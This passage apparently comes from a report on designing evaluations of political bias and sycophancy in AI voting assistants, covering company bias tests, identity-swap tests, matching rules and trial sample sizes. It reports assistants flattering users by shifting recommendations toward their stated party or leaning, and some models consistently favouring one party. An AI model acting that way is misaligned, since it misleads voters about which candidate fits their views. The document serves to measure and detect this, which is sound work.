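An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer when it learns a user's party. If a user says only that she is a Republican, that is the best evidence the assistant has about what she wants, and ignoring it would probably make its advice worse. Her party should matter much less once she has given her positions and priorities, so a test for sycophancy has to supply those as well.

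### What the companies test

AI companies have their own tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. For example, the neutral question about the US border with Mexico is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the most conservative version includes the claim that the country is "being invaded".

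A second model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it (a form of sycophancy), presents political opinions as the tested model's own, covers one side more fully or refuses without good reason. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which had scored 0.138. Strongly liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly conservative ones did.

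OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. Elections made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in September 2026. If they make up the same share of ChatGPT's responses, and all the biased responses were about elections, up to 2% of ChatGPT's election answers could be biased.

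The test leaves out web search because OpenAI treats finding and choosing sources as a separate matter. But an assistant learns about most local candidates by searching, so the test can't show whether the assistant searches harder for some candidates than for others.

Anthropic compares a model's answers to paired prompts. The test has 1,350 paired prompts, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model has to argue in one answer that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and in the other that it weakens it. A model loses points if it writes three solid paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

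The scores from that November were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A Claude model did the grading in 2025, which could bias the results because Claude was also one of the models being compared. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded answers to 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked.

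Writing two equally good essays is a different task from choosing between candidates. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but a later version, Grok 4.7, nearly always picked the Republican when Convovo's researchers demanded a name. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, but a later Gemini model recommended the AfD far too often. These comparisons suggest that designers shouldn't rely on a high score to predict an assistant's recommendations, though they don't prove that the test failed, because the models had changed.

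Even treatment of two sides also doesn't show that users vote correctly. An assistant that tossed a coin would favor neither party and get half of its recommendations wrong in two-candidate races. One that told Democrats to vote for the Democrat and Republicans to vote for the Republican would be just as even-handed, but no more useful than the party label. An assistant can also be wrong about both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of chatbots' election answers in Forum AI's audit contained a factual error. And an accurate comparison will look uneven if financial auditors found money missing from only one candidate's office.

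### Keep the preferences and swap the identity

A better test uses imaginary users who want the same things and differ only in who they say they are. An evaluator could write 500 sets of positions and priorities and send each to the assistant twice, once from a self-described Democrat and once from a self-described Republican. Every request should go into a new conversation, with memory turned off. In Loi's early tests of how models rate arguments, he presented the same argument under several names in one conversation, so he couldn't separate the effect of the name from that of the model's earlier answers. He later sent each version separately.

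The evaluator also has to know how often the assistant changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated. If it changes 15% of its recommendations on a repeat, as Gemini did in the German test, and 27% when the user's party is different, only about 12 of those 27 points are due to party.

The evaluator has to vary the preferences as well as the identity, because swapping the identity alone won't expose an assistant that recommends the same candidate to everyone. The table shows how often five imaginary assistants would recommend the Democrat in a two-candidate race.

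| Assistant | Views fit the Democrat, user is a Democrat | Views fit the Democrat, user is a Republican | Views fit the Republican, user is a Democrat | Views fit the Republican, user is a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user's views | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the user's party | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the Democrat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
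| Partly sycophantic | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |

Real assistants are more likely to resemble the last row than the others. Changing the user's views moves this assistant's recommendations by 60 points, and changing her party moves them by 20. It names the right candidate for 90% of users whose views fit their party and 70% of the rest. If 85% of test users are in the first group, it is right for 87% overall, and an evaluator who saw only that figure could easily miss the lower accuracy for the second group. Those users, whose party label is a poor guide, have the most to gain from good advice.

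Some of that 20-point effect may be defensible, because a lifelong Republican may want to support her party even when she disagrees with it on the issues. The evaluator can deal with this by having every user ask for a match on the listed issues alone. The evaluator can also swap details that users haven't given as reasons, such as their religion or job. Few real users announce their party in the first sentence, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, so some prompts should reveal it indirectly, such as by mentioning a union meeting or a gun club.

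Another version tests for flattery more directly. The preferences stay the same, but one user adds that she is leaning toward Ortiz and another that she is leaning toward Webb. The assistant should name the same match for both, which means telling one of them that her views match the other candidate's.

### Check the answers against a published rule

An assistant could pass the swap test by recommending the same wrong candidate to everyone with the same views, so the evaluator should also compare the assistant's recommendations with a published matching rule, such as the congruence formula, using positions that the parties or independent experts supplied.

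When two candidates are almost level, as Parties C and A were in the earlier example, or when the congruence and directional rules disagree, the evaluator should accept either candidate or a reply that calls them level. When one candidate clearly fits better and the assistant recommends another, she should record how much worse the recommended candidate fits and which party gained from the mistake.

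Suppose a test has 1,000 clear cases, half matching the Democrat and half the Republican, and the assistant gets 200 wrong. If its errors had no lean, about 100 would favor each party, and a split more uneven than 114 to 86 would occur only about one time in twenty. A split of 130 to 70 would be strong evidence of a lean.

A model that is balanced overall can still lean left or right on particular issues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can be liberal on average and conservative on climate change. Its errors might then cancel out across the whole test but still mislead users who care mainly about the climate. Evaluators should therefore also count errors for each issue.

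Summaries and lists of endorsements don't name a winner, so an evaluator can't use the rule to grade them directly. She can instead invent a candidate who is a Democrat in one version and a Republican in another, and check whether the assistant describes the same voting record differently. She can also check whether the assistant refuses one party's supporters more often. But she needs real voters to find out which reply helps people choose well.

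### Count correct votes in a trial

Only a randomized trial can show whether an assistant improves on whatever shortcut users would have relied on without it. The assistant should pass the tests for slant and flattery before anyone tries it on real voters, because a slanted one could change how they vote.

1. Before the election, the researchers ask participants about their positions, their priorities and what they want in an officeholder. They do this first because people may adopt the views of a candidate they have just chosen.
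2. They randomly assign half the participants to use the assistant for their ballot. The others use whatever they normally would, including party labels, friends and guesses. Forbidding them to use anything would make the assistant look better than it is.
3. Everyone votes in the same races, including some with no party labels on the ballot.
4. Everyone then sees all the available information about the candidates and says whether they would still vote the same way, as in Lau and Redlawsk's mock campaigns.
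5. The researchers compare the share of correct votes in the two groups, counting everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they never opened the assistant.

Suppose people using the baseline shortcut cast 70% of their votes correctly, and the researchers want to detect an assistant that raises this to 75%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it, and only a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. If each person votes in one race, each group needs

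*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05²

people. The 1.96 reflects the 5% chance and the 0.84 reflects the 80% chance. The middle part measures how much the results vary by luck, and the 0.05 is the difference between 70% and 75%. The answer is about 1,250 people per group, or 2,500 in all.

Real trials usually need more people. In the basic income experiment, 81% of participants completed the final survey, and a trial with that completion rate would have to recruit about 1,540 people per group. If only 60% of the assistant group use the assistant, and only they benefit, the 5-point gain shrinks to 3 points and each group needs about 3,550 people.

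The way researchers identify correct votes matters even more. They could calculate each person's correct vote from the answers in the first step instead of giving people a second look. Lau and Redlawsk's calculation agreed with volunteers' own verdicts about 74% of the time. If a calculation misjudges 26% of correct votes and 26% of incorrect ones, true correct-voting rates of 70% and 75% will appear as 59.6% and 62%. Detecting that difference takes about 6,500 people per group, so the second look is probably worth the extra time.

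Researchers can recruit fewer people if they ask each person about several races. Ten votes by one person provide less information than ten people's votes, because somebody who gets one race right is more likely to get the next one right. Even so, with a modest correlation of 0.2 between a person's votes, asking about ten races would reduce the number of people needed in each group from 1,250 to about 350. But a study of that size would measure only the average effect. In the mock campaigns, shortcuts helped sophisticated volunteers and hurt the least sophisticated, and an assistant could do the same. To measure the effect on low-information voters in one kind of race, researchers would need about 1,250 of them in each group.

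A trial with 1,250 people per group is too small to rule out slant, because it would reliably detect a change in a candidate's share of the vote only if the change was more than about 5.6 points. Detecting a one-point change would take about 39,000 people per group. Questioning an assistant costs much less than paying a participant. Cen and colleagues' four months of testing cost about $45,000, including free credits from the companies, and they sent almost 2.5 million requests to OpenAI's models alone. The same money would pay 2,500 trial participants $18 each. The researchers should therefore use automated tests to look for slant and the trial to measure correct votes.

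The automated tests also need repeating. Cen and colleagues saw several models' answers shift abruptly on September 3 and September 24, 2024, with no announced update to explain it. The changes were small, but a trial takes weeks, and a company may change its assistant before the results are ready. Researchers should save the answers that participants received. They should also repeat the swap and matching tests after every known update and again in the last weeks before the election, when most people ask about it.
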